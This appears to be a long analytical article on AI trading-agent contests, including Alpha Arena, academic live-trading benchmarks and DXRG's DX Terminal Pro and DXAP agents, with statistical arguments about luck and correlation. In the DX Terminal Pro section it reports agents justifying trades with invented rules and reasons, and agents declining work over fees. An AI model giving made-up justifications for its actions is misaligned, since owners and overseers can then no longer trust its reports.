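The returns come from AIgazine, a small AI news site. Some details of the instructions come from *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research project.

AIgazine ranks Grok's four accounts first, fourth, fifth and sixth. The sixth made a profit, so the second and third must have too, and the top six are evidently the six profitable accounts. The other seven models therefore made money in only two of their 28 accounts and lost roughly 40% overall.

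Sina reports Grok's return across all four contests as 12.11%, but the figures in the table average 10.2%. Some of these figures may have been taken from the live leaderboard at different times.

Grok earned about three percentage points more in Monk Mode than in New Baseline. That difference is far too small over two weeks to credit to the instructions. Profit is also a poor test of caution, because a model could follow the instructions, take smaller risks and earn less.

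A better test would compare each model's number of trades, leverage and largest loss in the two contests. Two weeks could be enough, because trading behavior varies much less by chance than profit does. If the instructions had no effect and each model were equally likely to trade more or less in Monk Mode, the chance of all eight trading less would be 1 in 256. Even if all eight did trade less, the modest goal might not be the reason, since Nof1 also gave the models specific risk and trading thresholds in that contest.

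The goal in Situational Awareness could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model needs a 20% gain to catch the leader before the contest ends. If the return on its remaining trades has a standard deviation (the typical size of a swing) of 5%, it has almost no chance, but with a standard deviation of 20%, its chance is about 16%. It is just as likely to lose 20%, but that hardly matters if only first place counts.

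Grok's largest gain came in this contest. The account's return rose from about 12% to nearly 35% in ten days, according to a second AIgazine report. This is consistent with the ranking having encouraged bigger bets, but one account isn't enough to show that it did.

Grok won with 158 trades in Situational Awareness, about 11 a day, whereas Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, about 101 a day. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the whole first season, so its daily rate rose about fortyfold, unless Nof1 counted trades differently. The harness, the assets and the goal had all changed between the two seasons, so a model's trading habits in one contest are a poor guide to its habits in the next.

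Fees make frequent trading expensive. If, hypothetically, every trade were worth $5,000 and cost 0.05%, 158 trades would cost $395 and 1,418 would cost $3,545, more than a third of the starting money. Sina points out that Grok may have traded less because it could see its rivals' results or because of market conditions. Its trade count in New Baseline would help separate these explanations.

### Season 2 has not started

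Nof1 was still preparing Season 2 in May 2026, according to Business Standard. Sina's later review lists the season as not yet started, so it has no results.

The models will be able to search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before a trade. Sina, citing an investor, says Nof1 will mainly test its own models. The company also plans a longer contest and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding. These would help show whether an agent outperformed the market it traded in.

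Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans to open its platform for building trading agents after Season 2. Its founder, Azhang, told Business Standard that giving a language model money and leaving it to trade is "not a thing yet."

### How much luck can do in 17 days

Qwen won the first season with a gain of about 22% in 17 days. To judge that figure, suppose an account's daily returns have a standard deviation of 5%, as would happen if it had twice its value invested in a coin that typically moves 2.5% a day.

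Good and bad days partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time:

5% × √17 = 20.6%

A 22% gain is therefore only about one standard deviation above zero. If returns follow a normal distribution, a trader with no skill and no costs would do at least this well about one time in seven.

The real accounts probably swung by more than 5% a day. DeepSeek's balance more than doubled in nine days of the first season and then lost over half its value, which would be extraordinary with daily swings of only 5%. Higher volatility makes a 22% gain even less surprising.

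The Sharpe ratio gives an idea of how long a convincing test would take. It is an account's average yearly return, minus what safe cash would earn, divided by the yearly standard deviation. Call these S, μ and σ, so that S = μ / σ. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average, known as its standard error, is σ / √T. Dividing the average by this uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t = μ / (σ / √T) = S × √T

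Researchers often look for a t-statistic of at least 2, because luck alone would produce one that far from zero only about 5% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for an investment fund, has an expected t-statistic of 2 after four years, so about half of such strategies would still fall short by then.

Over 17 days, the same strategy has an expected t of only 0.22. It would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach 2.

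Each model made thousands of decisions, but these provide much less evidence than thousands of separate bets would. Claude's 443 consecutive decisions to hold bitcoin, for example, all concerned one bet. Checking an account every minute also adds very little information about its average return, which depends almost entirely on the first and last balances.

A longer test would be better, but companies release new models so often that a model would be obsolete by the time it had a four-year record. Testing on historical prices isn't an easy substitute. Business Standard points out that a current model's training data already covers how prices moved in March 2020, for example. Researchers call this lookahead bias, and it is the main reason to test these agents in live markets.

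### The best of 32 accounts

Reports of a contest focus on the winner, and that makes luck look like skill. If 32 people each toss a coin five times, on average one will get five heads. Someone who hears only about that person might conclude that they are good at tossing coins.

A trading contest winner's return should be compared with what the best entrant would make on average if nobody had any skill. With six independent accounts, that is about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. At 5% daily volatility over 17 days, it is a gain of 26%, slightly more than Qwen made.

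Season 1.5 lasted about 14 days, which gives a standard deviation in returns of 18.7%. On average, the best of eight unskilled accounts would gain 27%, and the best of 32 would gain 39%. Grok's 34.59% return falls between these figures.

Ross's random-trading program tested more directly whether luck could explain the first season's results. About 10% of its runs matched the profit of the leading model in late October, by which time that model had more than doubled its money. This figure understates the role of luck, because any of the six models could have led. If all six had traded at random and independently, the chance that at least one would do so well is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. Nof1 accepted that early successes might be luck and promised more statistical rigour in later seasons.

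These calculations are a little unfair to Grok because they assume that an unskilled account breaks even on average. The average account in Season 1.5 lost about a third of its money. Grok's best account finished about 68 percentage points above that average, and all four of its accounts made money.

Suppose that the six profits had fallen on the 32 accounts at random. The chance that any one model would have had four of them is:

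8 × C(28, 2) / C(32, 6) = 0.33%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n. The result, about 1 in 300, would be strong evidence that Grok was different if its accounts were independent. They weren't, because the same model traded the same seven assets over the same two weeks. A single correct view of Nvidia, for example, could have put all four accounts in profit. In the extreme case, where each model's accounts rise and fall together, the contest in effect has only eight results, and one of them must be the best.

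Grok may still have traded better than the others. The simplest explanation that fits the trade counts is that it lost less to fees, which would be useful but wouldn't require any ability to predict prices.

### Why 32 results are not 32 tests

The accounts of different models also move together. On 10 October 2025, for example, all 21 agents in a simulated stock-trading study lost money because most of their stocks fell sharply, so it would be a mistake to count their losses as 21 separate failures.

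A standard formula estimates how many independent results a group of related ones is worth when calculating their average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts and ρ is the average correlation between their returns, which is 0 for unrelated returns and 1 for returns that always move together. With 32 accounts, the effective number is 4.4 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5.

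The actual correlation in Season 1.5 could be higher or lower than in these examples. But if most of the models were long when technology stocks fell, many of the 26 losses came from one event. The results would then reflect the effect of holding leveraged technology stocks in late November more than the general ability of language models.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a trading system called HedgeFundAgent with five different language models. On each asset, it returned exactly the same amount with every model, such as a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on ether. The system combines the opinions of 16 specialised agents, which evidently cancelled out the differences between models, so the five results for each asset provide no more evidence than one would.

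### Results from other contests

Jim Moran, a data entrepreneur who writes the blog Flat Circle, counted 11 market contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, Business Standard reports. The median is the middle result, so one lucky winner hardly affects it.

A contest can easily have a profitable winner even if each model is unlikely to make money. If eight independent models each have a 30% chance of making money, the chance that at least one does is 94%. The median return is therefore much better evidence of how a typical agent performs than the winner's return, and Flat Circle's count is a good reason to doubt that a typical agent makes money.

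The median agent's returns don't show whether the agents beat the market, because it could make 2% while the market rises 10%, or lose 5% while the market falls 20%. The 11 contests also differed in their rules and assets, and some of them probably covered the same market movements.

Three academic studies used live prices but simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) includes the 21 agents that all lost money on 10 October. Qian and colleagues ran a contest called Agent Market Arena. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock contest that began on 19 November 2025, the day Nof1 announced Season 1.5.

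| Study | Period | Agents and market | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 21 models, 15 large US stocks | All gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Same | Same 21 models, ten prediction markets | 4 gained and 17 lost; from −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 August to 30 September 2025 | Four agent designs, five models, Tesla stock | From −38.7% to +40.8%; holding Tesla made 46.9% |
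| Jiang and colleagues | 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026 | Several models with $10,000 each, US stocks and funds | DeepSeek-V3 +14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 +0.7%, GPT-5 −1.0%; S&P 500 fund about +4.3% |

LiveTradeBench's stock results are much better than Alpha Arena's, but the rules explain a large part of the difference. LiveTradeBench's agents could hold only stocks and cash, and could not borrow or sell short. They mostly decided how much to invest in a similar list of large companies, and all of them ended with modest gains.

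Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding. No agent beat holding Tesla, and most lost money on bitcoin, which rose 0.7%. Agents did better on BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell 6.9%, because an agent could beat buying and holding by shorting the stock or not owning it.

The study's scoring also leaves out trading fees. It gives an agent a return of zero whenever it chooses "hold", even though the study defines holding as keeping the current position. If an agent bought Tesla and then held it, any later gains would not count. The rankings may therefore partly reflect this scoring rule.

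The contest run by Jiang and colleagues overlapped with Season 1.5, which makes the two useful to compare. Claude and GPT-5 roughly broke even in Jiang's contest, which used simulated trades in ordinary stocks and funds, while most of the real-money accounts in Season 1.5 lost heavily. The contests differed in length, prompts and assets, so the comparison is far from controlled, but it suggests that leverage and trading costs caused much of the loss in Season 1.5.

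Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of Claude and GPT-5 to flaws in reasoning, such as a tendency to repeat the market consensus. That may be right, but seven weeks of returns is too short a record to establish it. DeepSeek beat the S&P 500 fund by about ten percentage points. If the gap between their annual returns had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap over seven weeks would have a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so DeepSeek's lead was only about 1.4 standard deviations. The best of several agents could easily have such a lead by luck.

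LiveTradeBench includes a more promising test of skill. Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each agent had held the portfolio it chose several days earlier. If an agent responds usefully to new information, its old decisions should do worse than its current ones. Delay reduced returns by about two percentage points in prediction markets, but a two-day delay in stocks raised them by 0.03 points.

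Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't trading at random. Their evidence is reasonable for prediction markets but very weak for stocks. Even in prediction markets, reacting to news didn't make most of the agents profitable.

### Bets on real events

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. These markets seem well suited to language models, which can read the news and estimate probabilities.

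In LiveTradeBench, the median agent lost 22.4% on Polymarket, a large crypto-based prediction market. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made 20.5% there, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4 lost 40.3%. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 33.7% on Polymarket.

Many agents also made the same mistake at the same time on a contract about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025. On 13 October, most of the agents abruptly switched from betting against a ceasefire to betting on one, and they made no profit from the change.

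Prediction markets could eventually provide better evidence of skill than stocks, because they offer many separate questions with clear answers. Suppose an agent always pays 50 cents for a contract and wins 55% of the time. Its average profit is 5 cents per contract, with a standard deviation of about 50 cents. After n independent bets:

t = 0.05 × √n / 0.50

This reaches 2 after 400 bets. An agent could place that many in far less than four years, as long as the questions were independent.

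LiveTradeBench's ten markets were far too few, and they overlapped. One contract was on whether Tether would become insolvent, and another was on whether USDT, the digital dollar Tether issues, would lose its peg. Both would probably pay out in the same crisis. Many of the questions also covered all of 2025, but the study ended in October, so the returns depended largely on price changes rather than correct forecasts.

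Real money would also add slippage, which Yu and colleagues left out by assuming that their agents' trades had no effect on prices.

### Better data and better execution

Moran argues that an agent from one of these contests would do better inside a top hedge fund, with access to private research and better ways of placing orders. This narrow claim is almost certainly true, because lower trading costs would improve nearly any strategy and a model can't act on information it doesn't have.

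Season 1.5 gave the models news, company data and memory, which they had lacked in the first season. Together they still lost about a third of their money, compared with 28% before. The markets and leverage rules were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra data was useless.

Azhang told Business Standard that models are good at research but don't know how much weight to give each signal, and that they choose poor times and sizes for their trades. The size of a bet can matter as much as its direction. Suppose an agent makes 20 even bets and wins 11. If it stakes 10% of its money each time, it ends with:

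1.1^11 × 0.9^9 = 1.105

That is a gain of 10.5%. If it stakes 40% each time, it ends with:

1.4^11 × 0.6^9 = 0.408

It has lost 59% of its money with the same predictions. A large loss in Alpha Arena therefore doesn't prove that a model couldn't predict prices.

Some evidence suggests that models can predict better than their trading results imply. In a market game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026), Claude and ChatGPT guessed which way markets would move about as well as five expert traders. Most of the experts also sized their bets sensibly.

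Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund using language models, reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. The firm has a commercial interest in the result, and the figure should be compared with a benchmark. If 68% of the estimates rose, a program that always answered "up" would have done just as well. A correct prediction also earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

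Professional funds handle these problems with separate systems for finding signals, choosing position sizes and reducing trading costs. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026) that public trading bots leave most of this out. He adds that many useful techniques are unpublished, so a model can't look them up. If a fund supplied them and the agent made money, much of the credit would belong to the fund's methods.

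### Would successful traders stay silent?

Izydorczyk finds the public results "indistinguishable from random", but he warns that successful traders would have little reason to publish. A profitable strategy tends to stop working when others copy it, so someone who found one in a large market could earn more by trading quietly than by attracting followers online.

Many organisers of public trading contests are individuals or young companies promoting another product. A hedge fund with a profitable agent would probably not enter one, so the contests may not show everything that language models can do in finance.

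People who lost money privately may also keep quiet, though, so silence isn't evidence of success. Publicity can make agents look more successful than they are, because one account's 34.59% gain makes a better headline than 26 losses. To know whether a private agent works, an outsider would need its complete trading record, including abandoned versions and accounts that lost money.

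## DX Terminal Pro and its 3,505 user-funded agents

From 26 February to 18 March 2026, AI agents traded memecoins for the owners of 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro. The owners supplied the money and the instructions, and the agents chose the trades. The software called the model 7.5 million times. The agents carried out about 300,000 on-chain actions and traded about $20 million. The median account ended with 49.2% of what its owner had put in.

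DX Terminal Pro had 3,505 agents, far more than Alpha Arena's 32 accounts. All 3,505 ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, so differences between their accounts came from the owners' instructions, the timing of trades and luck.

DXRG, the laboratory that ran the event, also wrote both papers about it. Anyone can check the deposits and trades on the Base blockchain, but the findings about the agents' reasoning come from DXRG's internal logs. The first paper, published in April 2026, mainly covered the software's reliability and did not give the median return. The second paper, published in September, gave the median return and also covered a later group of agents that traded perpetual futures.

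### Twelve coins and one survivor

DXRG (2026) announced the event as a contest between memecoins as well as between agents. Before the start, owners could allocate ether to the coins they preferred, which would determine how much money each coin's trading pool held. This gave people some influence on the market before any agent traded.

From the seventh day, the software would regularly eliminate the coin with the lowest market value, at set intervals, in a process DXRG called reaping. It would use the ether left in that coin's pool to buy the leading coin, and holders of the eliminated coin would receive some of the leading coin as compensation. After 21 days, the last remaining coin would open to public trading.

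*DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026), an article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, adds that the compensation became more generous with each elimination. It is a weak source, since it counts 16 coins, the number DXRG originally planned, when only 12 traded.

Owners needed one of DXRG's character NFTs to take part. Before the launch, the cheapest cost 0.0128 ether, or about $25, on OpenSea's *DX Terminal Pro* page. In its launch publicity, DXRG (2026) reported more than 1,500 participants and $6.1 million in deposits, so more than half of the eventual accounts joined after that.

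Every swap cost 2.3%. An agent that bought a coin and sold it again kept 0.977², or 95.5%, of its money if the price didn't move. The price had to rise by about 4.8% for the agent to break even, before any slippage.

The software called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the agent had to buy, sell or observe, which meant doing nothing. An agent that ran for the whole event made more than 6,000 decisions. The average account received about 2,140 calls, roughly a week's worth, so many owners must have joined late, paused their agents or left early. About one call in 25 led to an on-chain action.

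### What owners and agents could do

Barton and colleagues describe a strict division of powers:

| | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Add ether, withdraw unspent ether, change settings and strategies, pause the agent, order an emergency sale | Place an ordinary buy or sell order |
| Agent | Choose the coin, direction, size and moment of a trade, within the limits | Withdraw money, change settings or strategies, transfer ownership, use other contracts |

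DXRG made the remaining decisions. It chose the model, wrote the prompt, selected the coins and ran the software that checked each order.

Owners had five sliders, each running from 1 to 5: trading activity, appetite for risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write strategies in ordinary language and give each one a priority and an expiry date. When instructions conflicted, the prompt gave precedence to hard limits, followed by high-priority strategies, medium-priority strategies, the sliders and finally low-priority suggestions.

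The limits were enforced outside the model, so no strategy could override them. The agent's key worked only for swaps, and an owner could cap each trade at 5% to 100% of the available ether. The software also limited purchases of newly launched coins to 0.01 ether at first. That cap rose by 0.01 ether every five minutes and ended after 50 minutes, which stopped a few large accounts from buying most of a new coin at once.

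Only agents could trade, but owners could still choose trades for them. The prompt classed high-priority instructions such as "buy now" or "sell 50%" as immediate actions, to be carried out if possible. An owner could write a trade as a strategy and wait about five minutes for the next call. The agent might misread the instruction, and the hard limits still applied, but the decision was mostly the owner's. Barton and colleagues don't report how many trades started this way. An agent with a vague strategy or none had much more freedom.

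DXRG advertised that owners could withdraw ether at any time, but they could withdraw only what the agent hadn't spent. If the agent had put everything into coins, the owner first had to order an emergency sale or get the agent to sell, and either would incur fees and slippage.

### Five failures before the launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It ran tests with around 2,000 agents at a time, and it replayed 3,000 saved situations to compare versions of the prompt under identical conditions. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the reasons for the agents' decisions in 4,900 samples of their reasoning. Barton and colleagues report five main failures.

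In 57% of sell decisions, agents justified the sale with rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". Legalistic wording in the prompt and the agents' access to their own recent decisions, which they treated as precedents, seem to have encouraged this. DXRG removed the wording, explained that past decisions were only context, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share of sell decisions citing made-up rules then fell to 3%.

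The agents again invented reasons for their decisions when they traded real money. In their September paper, Barton and colleagues found invented reasons in 13.3% of trades early in the event and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41% to 54% of decisions to observe, with no lasting improvement. The 3% in testing covered only sales, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the fix worked less well than the test had suggested. Even at 6.1%, 300,000 actions would include about 18,000 trades made for invented reasons.

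Agents also worried too much about fees, which were the main reason in 32.5% of the cases where they chose to observe. When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, agents mentioned it in 3% of their reasoning samples. DXRG moved it to the first paragraph, without changing the wording, the model or the market, and the figure rose to 74%. This is the cleanest result in either paper on how the harness affects an agent.

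To solve this, DXRG mentioned the fee alongside the coins' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%. Fee-driven decisions to observe rather than trade fell below 10%.

It is unclear whether this helped the owners, because DXRG measured whether agents used their money but not whether they made a profit. Owners had deposited ether to have it traded, so an agent that ignored its strategy because of fees was arguably broken. But an agent that never traded would have kept all its ether, while the median account lost half.

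Agents also misunderstood the compensation for eliminated coins. In one test, a coin called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Many might have done better to hold the coin and collect the compensation, but the prompt described the crash first, and the agents took it as proof that their investment had failed. After DXRG rewrote the passage to begin with the compensation, the share of ether that agents had put into coins rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test group.

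Barton and colleagues say they gave the agents facts about the payout and let them decide what to do, but the final prompt was not quite neutral. It warned that selling early "can forgo compensation and add round-trip fee costs", but the published excerpt does not mention that the leading coin, in which the compensation was paid, could also fall.

A fourth failure was that agents misread numerical guidance. DXRG gave them minimum rates of observing for each level of the trading-activity slider as loose guidance, but they treated the rates as targets. At the highest activity setting, they traded on 8.3% of calls, less than the 10.7% at the middle setting. Some agents also read permission to "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to put a third of their money into each coin, and then traded constantly to keep the shares equal.

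After DXRG replaced the percentages with comparisons, the activity slider worked as intended. During the event, the share of calls that led to a trade rose from 2.8% at the lowest setting to 16.8% at the highest. The trade size setting worked even better. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether at the lowest setting and 95% at the highest. The holding style and diversification settings had weaker effects because other safety rules influenced the same decisions.

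Finally, some agents traded simply because time had passed since their last trade. They gave reasons such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago", where a tick is one call to the model. DXRG's servers determined the interval between calls, which had nothing to do with the market. DXRG banned trading at fixed intervals and removed repetitive entries from the agents' memory. Barton and colleagues say this reduced the behaviour but give no figures.

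The ban may have been hard to follow because the final prompt also told agents to count ticks. An agent that sold a coin had to wait eight ticks, or about 40 minutes, before buying it again, unless a high-priority strategy required the trade.

### When 1,544 agents bought FEET

On 1 March, 1,544 agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour. That was 45% of the 3,454 accounts active during the event. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute.

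The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they all saw the same market data. Each FEET purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum shown in the next agents' prompts, which made FEET look more attractive to them.

A simple example shows why this was dangerous for the buyers. Suppose agents spend 100 ether on a coin in a simple pool that already held 100 ether. Their coins are then quoted at twice what the agents paid, as with the snipers on Virtuals.

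If all the agents then sell, the pool can pay them only 100 ether, before fees. The first half of the coins sold brings in about 67 ether and the second half about 33. If each half cost 50 ether, agents that made the same bet gain a third if they sell early and lose a third if they sell late.

Barton and colleagues also looked at 908 launch-day buyers, apparently of FEET. Only 82 still held the coin when DXRG measured the results. Of those, 89% had a loss, and the 82 averaged a loss of 20.1%. The other 826 had already sold, so these figures don't show how a typical buyer did.

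Agents also sold in waves. DXRG counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. In the largest, agents made 438 sales of a coin called POOPCOIN, a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

That total is much weaker evidence of herding than the FEET episode, because ten accounts is a low threshold in such a busy market. Spread evenly over 21 days and 12 coins, 300,000 trades would come to about eight per coin every ten minutes. If half were sales, four sales per coin would be normal at the start. With only four coins left, the average would be 12, so an ordinary ten minutes would count as a cascade.

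Barton and colleagues also argue that the agents often disagreed despite sharing a model, because 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same coin in the opposite direction. This too would happen largely by chance. Agents that chose at random whether to buy or sell would produce a figure of about 87% with 12 coins being traded, and a higher figure as the number of coins fell.

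The agents' holdings became more alike during the event. Barton and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of coins that two accounts both held by the number that at least one of them held. Two accounts with three coins each, two of them shared, would score 2/4, or 0.5. The average score across pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some increase was inevitable because the eliminations left fewer coins to choose from.

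The shared model and prompt probably made the herding worse, but it's impossible to tell from this event by how much, because human memecoin traders also rush into whatever is rising and DXRG had no comparison group of people or other models trading in the same market.

The model may have contributed to agents crowding into the same coins by favoring certain names. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test, MEMEbench, in which DXRG reconstructed trading situations and swapped the coins' names while keeping the market data. Over 18,560 calls, models chose coins named after animals more often than others, although their explanations cited the market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen showed similar preferences, so using a mixture of models might not have prevented the crowding. This bias doesn't explain FEET's popularity, however, because FEET isn't an animal name.

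### Half the stake lost, 92% of the ether withdrawn

Owners deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. But according to Barton and colleagues, the median account ended with 49.2% of its stake, and only 16.2% of accounts, about 560, made a profit.

These figures can all be right because one agent's loss was often another's gain. An agent that bought at the top and sold at the bottom left most of its ether in the pool for others to collect. The coins had no earnings, so trading could only move ether between owners, apart from what went to fees or stayed in the pools.

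The winners may have done very well. Suppose that every owner deposited the same amount and that withdrawals represent the final results. Half of the accounts returned at most 0.492 times their stake, and another 33.8% returned at most their full stake. For the total to reach 0.921, the profitable 16.2% must have averaged at least:

(0.921 − 0.5 × 0.492 − 0.338 × 1) / 0.162 = 2.08

On these assumptions, they at least doubled their money on average.

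Another explanation is that the deposits almost certainly weren't equal, so the largest accounts affected the total far more than they affected the median. If nine owners each deposited 0.1 ether and lost half, while a tenth deposited 10 ether and withdrew 9.6, the median account would have lost 50%, but the ten owners together would have withdrawn 92% of their ether.

Some owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents never traded. An owner who deposited 10 ether and withdrew it untraded would add 10 to both totals. The 92% is therefore a poor guide to what an owner could expect after letting an agent trade.

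Fees account for part of the missing 395 ether. At 2.3%, about $20 million of trading would generate:

$20,000,000 × 0.023 = $460,000

Of this, about $400,000 would be the 2% protocol fee and $60,000 the 0.3% fee for the pools' liquidity providers. At roughly $1,920 per ether, apparently the price on OpenSea's page before the launch, the fees total about 240 ether, which is around 60% of the shortfall and nearly 5% of all deposits. The rest of the shortfall, about 155 ether, may have remained in the surviving coin's pool or in accounts that owners hadn't emptied.

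The median account lost half its money, while the average cost was only 5%. Most of the typical loss must therefore have come from buying and selling at bad prices, unless small accounts traded far more heavily for their size than large ones.

Each swap leaves 97.7% of the money after fees, so about 30 swaps of the whole balance would cut it in half. At the highest activity setting, an agent traded about twice an hour. If its owner also chose the largest trade size, it could in principle have lost half its money to fees in less than a day.

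The papers don't compare the agents' results with buying equal amounts of all 12 coins and holding them. Owners who kept their ether instead of funding an agent would have matched or beaten about 84% of the agents, measured in ether.

The median also depends on how DXRG valued any coins still in an account, and DXRG doesn't define what it calls the "true return". The median may also leave out coins that participants could claim later. According to MEXC, they could claim a share of up to 75 million units of the winning coin, or 7.5% of its supply. Trading volume determined 80% of each share, so an agent that had traded heavily and lost money could still earn its owner a large allocation.

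DXRG reports a 99.9% settlement rate, meaning that nearly every order that passed the software's checks went through on the blockchain. DXRG excluded rejected orders and counted settled orders as successes even if they lost money. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes only from DXRG's internal records.

### Did better instructions earn more?

In April, Barton and colleagues reported that owners who gave specific instructions, by setting exit conditions or changing particular settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to "outperform" or pick winners. Of 87 owners who used only the sliders and strategy screen and never chatted with their agents, 41% made a profit.

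The September paper repeats the figure of 4.2 but compares owners who wrote "concrete, numeric instructions" with "the median" instead. This is probably a mistake. If "the median" meant the overall rate of 16.2%, about 68% of the owners with specific instructions would have made a profit, but DXRG describes 41% as the highest rate in any group. The April comparison, which makes more sense, would mean that no more than about 10% of the owners with vague requests made money.

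As Barton and colleagues say, this is a correlation, because owners chose their own instructions. People who write precise exit conditions may also know more about memecoins, join at a better time or withdraw their gains sooner, so they might have done better with any wording.

Trading results could also have influenced the instructions. An owner who is losing money may start begging the agent to pick a winner, while an owner with a profit has good reason to set a selling price. DXRG's comparison would then make vague requests look like a cause of losses when they were partly a response to them.

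Even if exit conditions caused more accounts to finish in profit, they may not have raised owners' average return. If an agent sold everything after a 20% gain or a 50% loss, and prices moved at random, it would reach the gain first about 71% of the time, by the same calculation as for Claude's bitcoin trade. Most accounts with this rule would make a profit, but the average return before fees would be zero because the losses, though less frequent, would be larger. DXRG reports how often each group made money but doesn't report how much they made or lost.

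DXRG highlighted the group of 87 because it had the highest success rate. As with the winner of a trading contest, luck may explain part of the gap between 41% and 16.2%, though probably not all of it.

Accounts with mainly Chinese strategies were more often profitable than those with mainly English ones. About a quarter of the strategies and chats were entirely or mostly in Chinese. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, may have understood Chinese instructions better. Barton and colleagues considered this explanation but found that the Chinese-language owners also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were.

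DXRG could test both ideas by giving the same strategy to many new accounts and randomly varying how it is written. One test would give half the accounts a precise version and the rest a vague one, and another would give half a Chinese version and the rest an English one.

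## Why DXRG's second group of agents lost money

After DX Terminal Pro, DXRG let people create agents, known as DXAP, that traded perpetual futures on about 100 Hyperliquid markets. Most of these agents traded at live prices in paper accounts that started with $10,000 of simulated money. Only six of 19 users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues' September paper covers 8 June to 15 August 2026. By 26 July the agents had lost a combined $217,000, most of it simulated.

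Users created more than 500 agents, of which about 100 were active at a time. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, a newer model from Alibaba. Each agent made decisions at scheduled intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, and could also set triggers to run at other times.

The study combines paper and real accounts in its main results and gives no separate return for the real money. The simulator charged trading fees but left out the costs of slippage and funding payments. Fees account for about a third of the loss, and without them the agents would still have lost $148,000.

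The missing slippage was probably small for most trades. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) found that in late 2025 the median Hyperliquid market had about $420,000 of buy orders within 1% of the price, so a $5,000 sale would have used only about 1% of them. A trader also loses the gap between the best buying and selling prices on each round trip. *Public Trader Identity* found that in July 2026 this gap averaged 0.2 to 7 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) in the ten busiest markets, and it would usually be wider in quieter ones. Funding payments could have raised or lowered the agents' returns.

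The simulator also liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would. It used a maintenance margin of 0.4%, while Hyperliquid requires at least 1.25%. For a coin with a maintenance margin of 2.5% on Hyperliquid, the exchange would liquidate a long position at 20x leverage after the price fell 2.6%, but the simulator would wait until it fell 4.6%. Real accounts making the same trades would therefore have faced liquidation more often.

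### Did the humans really do better?

DXRG compared the agents with human traders on Hyperliquid over short periods ending on 15 August:

| | DXAP agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Accounts ahead over a week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| New positions that were long | about 78% | about 60% |

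The human sample came from Hyperliquid's leaderboard and included only accounts worth $1,000 to $100,000. This probably makes the humans' results look better than they were, because a trader who loses nearly everything falls below $1,000 and drops out of any sample based on current balances.

Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, avoided this error by selecting accounts based on their earlier balances. In about 11 months, at least 2,621 of the 10,395 larger accounts on the leaderboard lost most of their value through trading and didn't soon recover.

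That is about 0.5% of accounts a week, so traders who disappeared during the week of the comparison can't explain much of the gap between 15% and 53%. The bigger problem is probably that the sample includes only people who had survived the previous months. The leaderboard is also incomplete. Peng found 37,895 addresses on it, while *Public Trader Identity* counted 147,113 wallets trading in just ten markets in July 2026.

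The leaderboard's profit figures can be wrong too. Protos' *Hyperliquid leaderboards confuse traders as HYPE hits all-time high* describes a trader credited with more than $400 million of profit in 30 days without trading. DXRG doesn't say whether it used the leaderboard's profit figures, or explain why its weekly comparison covers 4,828 people when it describes a sample of 1,961.

The difference in winning trades may be partly luck. If the agents' 353 trades were independent, the standard error of their win rate would be:

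√(0.41 × 0.59 / 353) = 2.6 percentage points

However, trades on the same day depend on the same market movements. Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this made their error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected standard error is about 6.5 points, so the nine-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

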